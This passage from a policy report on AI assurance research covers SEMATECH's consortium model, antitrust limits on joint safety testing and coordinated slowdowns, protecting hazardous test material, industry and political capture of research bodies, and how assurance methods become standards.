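SEMATECH first tried to encourage chip makers to join and pay dues by delaying non-members' access to its results. An equipment maker that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year. SEMATECH also licensed its own knowledge only to members for two years, then to other US companies for a nominal royalty.

Suppliers bore much of the cost of the sales ban. Moore recalled that many of them were one-product firms, which often lasted only as long as the industry needed that product. Losing a year of sales to every chip maker outside the consortium was serious for such a firm. According to Irwin and Klenow, equipment makers and non-members criticised the ban vehemently, and SEMATECH suspended it in late 1991.

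SEMATECH also dropped the two-year licence. Irwin and Klenow don't explain why, but the change fits the consortium's shift towards supporting its suppliers, since it made little sense to pay for their survival while limiting how many companies could use the results. Members kept a smaller advantage, the right to buy SEMATECH-funded equipment six to nine months before anyone else.

A long period of exclusivity would suit assurance even less, because a regulator is unlikely to rely on a test that only some companies may use. But a head start of a few months could work well. Members could use a new test to find and fix failures in their products before outsiders ran the same test on them. This would reward members for joining and make them less afraid of what the centre might discover.

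### Engineers on loan

About 220 of SEMATECH's 400 technical staff were on loan from member companies for 6 to 30 months. Several executives told GAO that technology spread most easily through this kind of personal contact. That is plausible, since much of what an engineer knows about running a difficult machine never gets into a report.

Companies also learned something about their rivals through the loans. Before SEMATECH, fear of antitrust law had kept chip makers from discussing their work except at certain conferences. In the National Research Council proceedings, Moore said that once they could talk, they found they were all working on essentially the same problems, and could cut duplicated research and avoid some dead ends. He admitted that the effect was hard to quantify.

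Small companies found it hard to take part. Executives at firms such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not spare their best engineers to work in Austin for a year or more. A start-up would have the same difficulty joining an assurance centre, because it may have only two or three people who understand how its model was trained.

Secrecy would also be a problem. An engineer on loan to a team that tests AI systems might see where a competitor's system fails, whereas SEMATECH's engineers mostly worked on suppliers' machines. The centre could have engineers on loan develop methods on sample systems, as DARPA's contractors did, and leave tests of members' products to its permanent staff.

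### What a CRADA protects

Cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) with federal laboratories give companies stronger protection than SEMATECH's later rules did. Federal law bars a laboratory from disclosing trade secrets or confidential business information that a company brings to the project. The laboratory may also withhold the results of the joint work for up to five years, even from freedom-of-information requests, if they would have been confidential had they come from the company.

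The patent terms depend on who makes the invention. A company can keep what its own employees invent, and normally gives the government a free licence to use it. If a laboratory employee makes or helps make the invention, the company gets at least the option of an exclusive licence in an agreed field of use. In exceptional cases, such as an unmet need in public health or safety, the government can make the company license the invention to others.

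These terms suit assurance less well than they suit a company that wants to turn a laboratory's discovery into a product. If a federal laboratory tested a chatbot under a CRADA and withheld the results for five years, the developer would probably have replaced the chatbot several times before the public learned how it had performed. The law permits that delay but doesn't require it, so the laboratory can negotiate for earlier publication. An exclusive licence would be a mistake for almost any test meant to become a standard, because other companies would need the owner's permission to use it.

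### Joint research under US antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, including those to fix prices, divide markets or limit output, as illegal *per se*, which means a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the agreement harmed competition. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. Companies that lose a private suit normally pay three times the damage they caused.

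Supporters of the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 argued that the threat of such suits was holding back American technology. Congress extended the law to joint production in 1993 and to standards bodies in 2004. It now offers three kinds of protection:

- Courts must apply the rule of reason to joint research and to the development of standards.
- A joint venture or standards body that has notified the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) pays only actual damages. If a rival proves a loss of $10 million, the venture owes $10 million instead of $30 million.
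- A venture or standards body that wins in court may be able to recover its legal fees.

Flamm and Wang call this a partial exemption. The Justice Department, the FTC, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all still sue. The 2004 extension protects the standards body but not the companies that sit on its committees.

The law covers most of what an assurance centre would do. Its definition of a joint venture includes experiments, testing models and prototypes, and exchanging research information. It excludes exchanging price, cost or sales information that the research doesn't need, as well as agreements to divide a market and most agreements about how members sell their products. Aircraft makers could therefore develop and run a test for taxiing systems together, but the law probably wouldn't protect an agreement not to sell systems that fail it. Each company has to decide alone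 whether to sell a failing system, unless a regulator decides for all of them.

### How much could AI laboratories share?

Felstead applied this law to the companies that build the most advanced AI models. He concludes that joint safety testing, incident reports and jointly developed models for use in testing are unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns, and that courts would probably uphold most of this work under the rule of reason. The remaining uncertainty may still deter companies, because an investigation is expensive and embarrassing even if it finds no violation.

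The 1984 law protects people who are "making or performing a contract" for joint research, so it may not cover informal exchanges between laboratories. This slightly favours a cooperative centre, because its members sign an agreement anyway.

An agreement to pause development is much riskier than joint testing. Felstead considers four versions of a pause that would follow when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities:

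| Type of pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Companies sign a contract to pause when any one of them finds a dangerous model | High, because a court may treat it as a *per se* illegal limit on output |
| Each company promises a shared auditor that it will pause when told to | Considerable, although an independent auditor and objective tests would help the defence |
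| A law or regulation requires the pause | None |

Felstead suggests that Congress could reduce the uncertainty by amending the 1984 law to cover pauses that are temporary, transparent and open to review. It could also copy a 2015 law that lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. In May 2025, the Law Reform Institute, which drafts model legislation, was working on a version for AI.

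The agencies could act without Congress by issuing new guidelines. Their 2000 guidelines had "safety zones" for joint research if at least three independent efforts could serve as close substitutes. That would have been little help to a venture that included all the leading AI developers, and the agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 anyway.

A laboratory can also ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance. The department may reply that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Even a favourable answer describes only the department's present intentions and doesn't stop anyone else from suing. Felstead found no sign that an AI laboratory had asked for a review, and suggests that companies may fear the department would decline to answer.

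The legal analysis is careful, but there is little evidence that antitrust law is what stops the laboratories from sharing, and most of it comes from Anthropic's own requests for clearer rules. Companies have other good reasons to hide their failures, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models without an antitrust exemption. A company that says antitrust law stops it from sharing ordinary assurance research should first explain why it hasn't signed a joint research agreement, notified the agencies and asked for a review.

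### The dispute over a slowdown

In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC asked for comments on new guidelines for cooperation between competitors. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged the agencies to include a safe harbour for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

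Some members of Congress wanted to go further. Representative Latta of Ohio proposed the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, which would have exempted exchanging information about AI security risks and coordinating delays to reduce those risks. In July, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The Office of Senator Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) describes the bill's protection as an affirmative defence, so a company accused of breaking antitrust law would have to show that it had worked in good faith and only on a covered security risk. PRIA's summary of the bill, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, adds that companies would have to notify the Justice Department and that courts could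 stop conduct that harmed competition.

The bill covers only defined security risks. Research on ordinary reliability, such as whether a network can keep an aircraft on a taxiway, would probably still depend on the 1984 law.

The argument became much more public on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing development. Amodei wanted the government to mediate the companies' discussions, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the work could begin without an exemption. The leaders of SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind also responded favourably the same day.

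Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Fortune, 2026) reported that they alleged the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable, and that they wanted to represent paying subscribers nationwide. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the plaintiffs also cited a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged the competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The plaintiffs did not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down.

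The plaintiffs' main difficulty will be proving an agreement. Executives who endorse the same idea in public on the same day have not necessarily promised one another anything, and courts have refused to treat parallel behaviour alone as a conspiracy. But an agreement to develop AI more slowly would be close to the kind of limit on output that courts condemn without asking about motives. The case doesn't challenge joint research on tests, but it gives companies' lawyers a reason to be nervous about any meeting where rivals discuss both safety and release dates.

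The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned whether companies were sincere in asking for regulation while also seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption "a ruse". The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

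In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published anonymous replies from antitrust experts to a question about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. Only one expert in the published replies was open to an exemption. Another suggested that a standards body could deal with safety concerns under existing law. A third preferred regulation, arguing that the major developers had shown they would not put safety first.

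One expert raised a more basic legal problem. The rule of reason weighs effects on competition, and greater safety is not, strictly speaking, a benefit to competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that banning competitive bids among engineers would prevent shoddy and dangerous work. Companies that agree to delay a product may therefore be unable to defend the agreement by showing that the delay made people safer. Companies that develop a test together have an easier defence, because they can argue that sharing the work makes research cheaper and products better.

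Another expert warned of a long history of "industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest US car makers and their trade association of using a joint research agreement to delay pollution controls. The companies settled without a trial. If the accusation was correct, the agreement let each company do less because it knew that its rivals would do no more. A general antitrust exemption for AI safety work could protect a similar arrangement.

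The experts' majority view is persuasive on assurance. A joint test programme needs the agencies to state clearly that they regard it as research, and it may need a review of its agreement, but it does not need permission to limit what companies sell.

### Information that could help an attacker

Some information should stay secret even if every company is willing to share it. A collection of prompts that defeat a chatbot's safeguards is as useful to criminals as it is to developers. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may contain questions and correct answers that nobody should publish.

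A centre can handle such material with tiers of access, much as cybersecurity teams label their warnings to show how far recipients may pass them on. For a test about dangerous viruses, the tiers might work like this:

- **Public:** the purpose of the test, the number of questions, the way experts marked the answers, and the overall results.
- **Approved laboratories:** the questions and the marking guide, so that somebody else can repeat the test.
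- **The developer and a few vetted staff:** the model's dangerous answers and the prompts that produced them.

Information shared with every member of a consortium as large as NIST's would not stay secret for long, so membership alone is not a useful tier of access. But if only the largest developers could see a test that buyers had come to expect, newcomers would struggle to pass it, and antitrust authorities would have good reason to object. The centre could avoid this by testing any company's system on request without revealing the questions.

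Many security secrets also become less dangerous with time. Once developers have fixed the weakness behind an attack, publishing the attack helps other companies check their own systems. But instructions for making a virus stay dangerous no matter how good the safeguards become. Each restriction should therefore have a stated reason and a review date, so that the centre has to reconsider whether secrecy is necessary.

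The company whose product failed should not choose the tier, since it could describe an embarrassing result as dangerous. The centre's staff could decide after hearing from the company, and an outside security expert could check a sample of their decisions. Even when an attack has to stay secret, the centre can usually publish how many attacks it tried and how many succeeded.

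## Who controls the research questions and the findings?

Companies and politicians can capture a research body through a series of decisions, many made long before it publishes results. Outsiders can check these decisions individually.

| Decision | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Choice of topics | Who may propose or veto a project, and which proposals the body turned down |
| Methods and thresholds | Who set the pass mark, and whether they had already seen results |
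| Access to systems | Whether the testers or the developer chose what to examine, and for how long |
| Publication | Who can delay, edit or stop a report |
| Movement of staff | Who pays the researchers, and where they work afterwards |
| Renewed funding | How much the largest funder pays, and when its commitment ends |

### From the agenda to the next grant

SEMATECH's dues drew wide criticism for favouring the largest firms, which paid a smaller share of their sales than small firms did. Irwin and Klenow add that small companies might have had little influence on the research agenda even if they had joined. They also cite the economist Linda Cohen, who argued in 1994 that government-supported joint ventures concentrate on research their members can profit from rather than on more general knowledge.

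The complaint about the agenda is more speculative than the one about dues, which rests on simple arithmetic. Most small chip makers never joined, and there seems to be no public list of projects that the large members blocked.

Food research shows more clearly how funders can steer topics. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a survey of projects that food companies sponsored. About 40% dealt with lack of exercise as a cause of ill health and 10% with highly processed food. Even if every study were sound, the public would still get a distorted picture. It is less clear how far companies shift the agenda of whole universities. According to *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?*, earlier studies disagree, and most relied on case studies or on asking researchers, who may not notice the influence.

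Sponsors can also control findings more subtly, through the choice of methods. The same review of industry and health research cites a 2006 overview of clinical trials, which found that in most industry-funded trials the company compared its drug with a placebo, another of its own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. None of these comparisons can show that a competitor's drug works better. In AI, a developer can run many benchmarks and publish only the flattering results, and *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) lists selective reporting among the main weaknesses of current evaluation. A joint centre could instead set limits that are too lenient. If every car maker's detector misses about one pedestrian in 500, a committee of car makers is unlikely to set the limit at one in 1,000. An institute that sells assessments against its own criteria, as Fraunhofer IAIS does, also has a financial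 interest in where the limit is set.

Access determines what testers can find. Boeing let outside researchers test TaxiNet but didn't describe its training images to them, which made the test fairer. But a developer can also restrict access to protect itself, for instance by allowing only a few days of testing or providing a version that differs from the one it will sell. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation of its models would create meaningful oversight. That depends on details few outsiders see, such as who can end the testing and whether the evaluators may repeat it after the developer changes the model.

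Whoever controls publication also controls what readers learn about the sponsor. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined 192 trials that compared statins, which lower cholesterol, with each other or with other drugs. Of the 95 papers that declared industry funding, only 20 explained the sponsor's role. In 19 of those, the sponsor had supplied the drug, analysed the data or helped to write the paper. NIST's rule that consortium members may make only one approved statement has a similar effect, because it stops members from telling readers how the work was done.

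Staff often move between companies and research centres for good reasons, as SEMATECH's engineers on loan did, but an engineer who expects to return to an employer has a reason to avoid embarrassing it. When staff move from a centre to a regulator, the regulator may be slow to criticise a method they helped to write. The office that regulates Defence's vessels gained expertise when Rachel Horne moved there from the Australian centre, and there is no sign that her move affected any decision.

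All the other kinds of pressure are more effective on an organisation that depends on renewed funding. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many AI assessors are small and can easily become dependent on the companies they assess. An assessor with four clients who pay equal amounts loses a quarter of its income if one leaves because it objects to a report. SEMATECH could survive the loss of three dissatisfied members because 11 others still paid dues.

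### Does industry funding change the results?

Medicine has the best evidence on whether funding affects findings, because thousands of drug trials resemble one another and most name their sponsor. Researchers can sort the trials by funding and count how often the results in each group favour the product. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes the largest such comparison, a 2017 review by Cochrane, a network that specialises in systematic reviews. The review combined 75 studies, which together compared more than 8,000 trials.

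Studies with industry funding were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the drug or device worked (95% confidence interval 1.19–1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19–1.51). If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 industry-funded studies would. The usual measures of trial quality, such as whether patients knew which treatment they were getting, did not explain the difference. Sponsors probably gain more from choosing comparisons that favour their product, or from leaving results unpublished, than from running trials badly.

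*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* compared trials funded only by industry with trials funded jointly by industry and others. The results favoured the sponsor's product in 279 of 303 industry-only trials (92%) and 85 of 106 jointly funded trials (80%). The odds of a favourable result were 2.9 times as high when industry was the only funder (confidence interval 1.5 to 5.4). This suggests that mixed funding may help, but the difference could also arise because companies pay the whole cost of trials for the products they are most confident about.

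Evidence linking industry funding to positive findings is weaker in nutrition research. *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* cites an analysis in which industry-funded studies reported only 3.2% more positive findings than others. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* found no significant link in 67 trials of additives to infant formula. Of the 40 industry-funded trials, 32 had positive conclusions, compared with 7 of the 11 that declared other funding. Eleven trials are too few to tell whether this gap of 16 percentage points is real or due to chance.

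AI developers have the same incentive as drug companies to report favourable results, since both make money when a test goes well. But drug companies normally have to register a trial's main outcome in advance, while chatbot developers can decide after testing which benchmarks to mention, so the bias in reported results could be larger in AI.

However, these studies mostly concern companies testing their own products. Members of a joint research centre would notice a test that favoured one rival, but they would be much less likely to object to a threshold that suited all of them. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* also points out that less is known about the effect of industry money outside clinical trials. That gap matters here because developing an assurance method is closer to basic research than to a drug trial.

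Research on medicine is therefore good evidence that industry money can bias AI assurance research, but a poor guide to how large that bias is. Nobody appears to have made a similar count for AI, and it would be hard to make one because few assurance studies test the same question with the same method.

### What would be lost without industry?

Assurance research cannot simply exclude companies, because it needs things that only they have. Berkeley's researchers could not have found TaxiNet's failures if Boeing had refused to share the network. Strauss and colleagues concluded that outside researchers cannot get the data they need on how AI systems behave in use. Companies also employ many of the people who know how to train the largest models, and a government laboratory will struggle to match their salaries.

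Industry can also make research more relevant. Renault's quality managers knew which welds worried them, and a university team working alone might have spent three years on a different problem. Excluding companies would not necessarily produce a better agenda, since universities in Strauss and colleagues' sample paid almost as little attention to high-risk uses as companies did.

These are good reasons to involve companies in the work, but not to let them control it. A car maker does not need a vote on the pass mark or the right to stop a report in order to provide images, explain how its detector works and tell researchers which failures its engineers fear. A company may refuse to help unless it gets such rights, but a centre can resist that demand more easily if a regulator requires the evidence or if other companies are willing to take part.

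### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) in Boston has studied air pollution since 1980. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) normally provides half of HEI's core funding, and the vehicle and engine makers that the agency regulates provide the other half. The companies had a reason to pay because a 1977 amendment to the Clean Air Act required them to make sure that new emission controls did not create an unreasonable risk to health, and few people would have trusted studies that the companies ran themselves.

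An independent board governs the institute. Its first chair was Archibald Cox, the prosecutor who had investigated President Nixon over Watergate. Two committees of scientists do most of the work of protecting the research from its sponsors:

- The Research Committee sets priorities after consulting the sponsors, invites proposals, chooses the researchers and oversees their work.
- The Review Committee takes no part in choosing or supervising a study. When the researchers finish, it examines their report and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses.

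HEI then publishes the report and the commentary together, whether or not the sponsors like the result. People who chose a project and supported it for three years will not want to find that it failed, even if they have no financial stake in the result. The division between the committees addresses this problem.

HEI faced its best-known test over the Six Cities study. *An Association between Air Pollution and Mortality in Six U.S. Cities* (Dockery et al., 1993) followed about 8,000 adults for 14 to 16 years. After allowing for smoking and other risks, it found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The EPA relied on this study when it set limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the data, but the Harvard researchers had promised participants confidentiality, so Harvard asked HEI to arrange an independent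 reanalysis.

HEI chose a team under Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, which also re-examined a much larger study that used data from the American Cancer Society. Krewski and colleagues (2000) described the work in *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society Study of Particulate Air Pollution and Mortality*. They had access to the confidential data and proceeded in three steps:

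1. They audited the data by comparing samples with the original records, such as questionnaires and death certificates.
2. They repeated the original calculation. The increase in the death rate came out at 28% instead of 26%.
3. They tried other statistical models and added factors that the original researchers had left out, including other pollutants and features of each city.

The link between fine particles and deaths survived most of these changes. It was stronger among people with less education, which the original study had not reported. In the American Cancer Society data, allowing for sulphur dioxide weakened the link considerably. HEI published these complications as well as the main result. Vehicle makers had helped to fund an institute whose work strengthened the case for tighter pollution rules, which is better evidence of the institute's independence than a statement of principles.

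Even after the reanalysis, opponents of the EPA's rules continued to object that the raw data were secret, and in 2013 a US House committee subpoenaed the agency for them. In 2017 the epidemiologist James Enstrom argued that the American Cancer Society data showed no significant effect with better pollution measurements, but the original researchers rejected his analysis. An independent team with full access can convince people who are unsure, but it will not satisfy people who want to check the work themselves.

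HEI's structure also leaves its sponsors some influence. They comment on research priorities, and either could threaten to stop funding the institute. Critics can reasonably suspect that HEI avoids topics that would drive a sponsor away, and a good record on published studies cannot rule that out.

The HEI model would need changes to work for AI. The reanalysis took about three years, which is too slow for studying most chatbots. HEI also mostly studies pollutants that every manufacturer's vehicles emit, so a bad result does not single out one company, as a study of failures in one developer's model would. HEI's approach best fits research on general methods, such as whether a popular test of chatbots predicts harm in actual use. A similar institute could also reanalyse safety claims based on confidential company data, if the company agreed before the work began that the results would be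 published.

### Political control of the US testing centre

Political control can do as much damage as commercial control. The federal government's AI testing centre is NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Political pressure on the centre could affect evidence that many others rely on.

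Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, November 2026). The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. At the time of the story, it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research.

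The centre's leadership changed repeatedly. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, left in July after about three months, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The head of NIST then took over as acting director. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre.

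The halt in publication began in June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal report, said administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while they implemented a new executive order. The officials, including Cairncross, were increasingly worried that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The centre was expected to continue testing models and share its findings within the government.

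Under the same order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency were to develop a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. This could help security, but it moves control of publication from a measurement agency to an intelligence agency.

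Objections came from both parties. Republican senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let the centre publish where possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and he praised the centre's public reports on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Such reports are useful, but they were also convenient for a government competing with China, so the centre's ability to publish equally critical findings about American models is a better test of its independence.

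Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). The statement does not mention CAISI by name.

The government was also secretive about the rules for testing. In August 2026, officials completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that they had not released it. Companies that had not been briefed might therefore not take part, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration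 later refused to give key documents to Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, despite agreeing to settle the non-profit's public records lawsuit.

There is a reasonable case for bringing the centre closer to the White House. Some people told the Associated Press that the move could give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor. Security is a good reason to withhold dangerous prompts and detailed test questions, but not every report.

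No public evidence shows that officials changed a finding or protected a particular company, but the halt in publication makes such interference much harder to detect. Even if every internal report is accurate, the documented events seriously reduce the centre's independence because they affect publication, staff and access to information about methods. The centre's small budget also gives it little ability to resist.

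### Natcast and the withdrawal of public money

A government can also end a research body by taking back its funding. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress told the Commerce Department to establish a national semiconductor research centre as a partnership with industry. A new non-profit, Natcast, was to run it. The department signed a long-term funding agreement with Natcast in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration.

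In August 2025 the department, by then under Lutnick, announced that it was taking back $7.4 billion. It argued that the Biden administration had created Natcast unlawfully, because an agency needs permission from Congress to set up a corporation. Lutnick also accused Natcast of serving as a slush fund for Biden's allies. Congress had clearly authorised the research centre, but it was open to dispute whether it had authorised a separate corporation to run it.

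Natcast's loss of federal funding shows the risk of relying on one funder, although it was not a response to a finding that the government disliked. SEMATECH's federal grant also ended, but SEMATECH chose the date, and its members were ready to pay for the work themselves. Natcast depended almost entirely on public money and had no time to find another source of income. An AI assurance centre in that position would have a strong reason to avoid offending the current administration.

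### Safeguards

Some protections cost little, but each stops only certain kinds of pressure.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| A published list of rejected projects, with reasons | Quiet vetoes by large members or officials | Researchers not proposing a project because they expect a veto |
| Pass marks fixed before testing | Moving the limit to suit the results | Agreement on a lenient limit from the start |
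| A written right to test the version on sale | Developers supplying an easier version | Developers changing the system afterwards |
| Separate committees to choose and review projects | People judging work that they selected | Pressure on the body that appoints both committees |
| A duty to publish by a set date, with narrow security exceptions | Companies or officials delaying bad news | Vague conclusions that nobody finds useful |
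| Disclosure of past employers and a waiting period before new jobs | Researchers favouring a likely employer | The loss of people who do not want to wait |
| Funding from several sources for several years, on a clear legal basis | One funder threatening the centre's survival | A shared interest among all the funders |

The duty to publish is probably the most valuable of these, because it helps people notice when the others fail. It should bind the government as well as the companies, and neither should decide alone what counts as a security exception.

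These rules still leave open who chooses the evaluator when a company wants its product assessed. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit and oversee evaluators and assign one to each audit. AI companies that opted in would pay fees to support the evaluators. Caroline Siegel Singh, who co-wrote the proposal, is also among the critics whom the Associated Press quoted on CAISSI.

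When the clearinghouse assigns evaluators, a company can't shop around for a lenient one. If the clearinghouse chooses at random among five equally qualified evaluators, the strictest can expect a fifth of the work, whatever it found last time, but it may get none if companies choose.

Pollution control provides good experimental evidence for this idea. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less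 likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the trial changed several things at once, it does not show how much assignment alone achieved. It also concerned pollutants that a second auditor could remeasure, whereas experts may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful.

Financial auditing is a model for the oversight part of the proposal. NTIA's *Financial Assurance* explains that Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit that sets auditing standards, after accounting scandals in the early 2000s. Companies still choose their own auditors, so the clearinghouse would go further. The board's history also shows that such a body needs political protection. MIAG (2025), a group of investor representatives, objected to a bill in Congress that would have abolished the board and given its work to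 the federal securities regulator, an idea Congress dropped.

The Federation of American Scientists expects recent Supreme Court decisions to weaken the independence of federal agencies, which is partly why it wants private evaluators to do the testing. But a federal clearinghouse would still decide which evaluators are accredited and who gets each job. An administration that wanted less critical reports could change those decisions without interfering in any test. A public rule for assigning jobs at random would make this harder, as would requiring written reasons for refusing accreditation.

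The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. A clearinghouse that assigns evaluators fairly but lets developers define the test would run these risks. The opt-in fee is another weakness, because a company that expects a bad report can stay out unless a law or an important customer requires it to take part.

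## How much of this research has become standards in use?

SEMATECH has the best-documented success. In 1990 it began developing a way to calculate the full cost of owning a chip-making machine, and by 1995 the industry had a published standard for it, which companies then used widely. Research on AI assurance has produced a code for uncrewed boats, an assessment catalogue, a lot of software and several drafts. Few documents show anyone outside the projects relying on these to approve or buy a product.

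### From a research result to recorded use

A monitor that stops a taxiing aircraft when its neural network goes wrong would pass through six stages:

1. Research result: engineers show in a simulator that the monitor catches most of the network's mistakes.
2. Tested method: they write down the procedure, and people try it on real aircraft, preferably including some the engineers did not build.
3. Draft: a committee writes down what such a monitor must detect, how to test it and what records to keep.
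4. Published standard: the committee's members vote for the text, and a standards body publishes it.
5. Requirement: a regulator accepts the standard as a way to meet its rules, or a buyer puts it in a contract.
6. Recorded use: an approval or a contract for a particular aircraft cites the standard.

Methods do not always go through these stages in order. At least eight SEMATECH members had adopted its cost model by 1992, three years before the standard came out. A regulator can also accept a company's own method without any standard, but the next company then has to make its case from the beginning.

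People often carry ideas from a research project to standards committees or regulators, but their presence there does not show which ideas they got accepted. Rachel Horne, for example, moved from the Australian centre to the office that regulates Defence's vessels, but the office's guidance would have to cite the centre's code or reuse its text to count as adoption.

### Who votes on a standard?

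Many general AI standards come from SC 42, a joint committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Its voting members are countries, not research centres. Each country has a national committee, which can include companies, universities and public agencies. The private sector leads the American committee, INCITS/AI. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), a set of slides, describes government agencies as one group of stakeholders among many. In the slides, NIST also invites Americans to help "form coalitions to push back on ill-founded work", which suggests how political the process can be.

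Under ISO's rules, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 30 participating countries are the only voters, eight votes against are enough to stop it. A centre with a good method therefore needs supporters on several national committees. Large companies can help, because they have staff in many countries.

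At SEMI, the trade association that publishes standards for chip-making equipment, volunteers from equipment suppliers and chip makers write the drafts and a technical committee votes on them. SAE International, one of the two bodies writing aviation's standard for machine learning, treats its committee members as individual experts, although their employers usually pay for their time.

### Why might nobody use a published standard?

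The simplest reason developers don't adopt a standard is that they aren't required to. A developer that already sells its product without complying gains little from paying to comply, unless a regulator, an insurer or a large customer asks for it.

Users may also need help adopting a standard, and a research centre could easily regard that work as somebody else's job. SEMI published its reliability standard, E10, in 1986. When SEMI revised it ten years later, a committee set up a task force on education and adoption, led by Vallabh Dhudshia of Texas Instruments, according to Semiconductor Digest. SEMATECH's manufacturing arm later released a web-based calculator that produced reports in the form E10 requires, and Reliable Plant's *ISMI offers software for equipment reliability performance tracking* reported that the basic version was free.

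Some standards are hard to use because the assessor cannot get the necessary information. A standard might require checking the training data, but a company that buys access to a language model does not have that data. Other standards are so general that almost any developer could claim to follow them, so a buyer learns little from the claim.

### SEMATECH's cost model

A chip maker that compares two machines only by price may choose the wrong one, because a cheap machine can break down often or ruin many wafers. Wouters and Sandholzer, in *Management accounting and R&D cooperation*, give the basic formula for cost of ownership:

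COO = (C_F + C_V + C_Y) / (TPT × Y × U)

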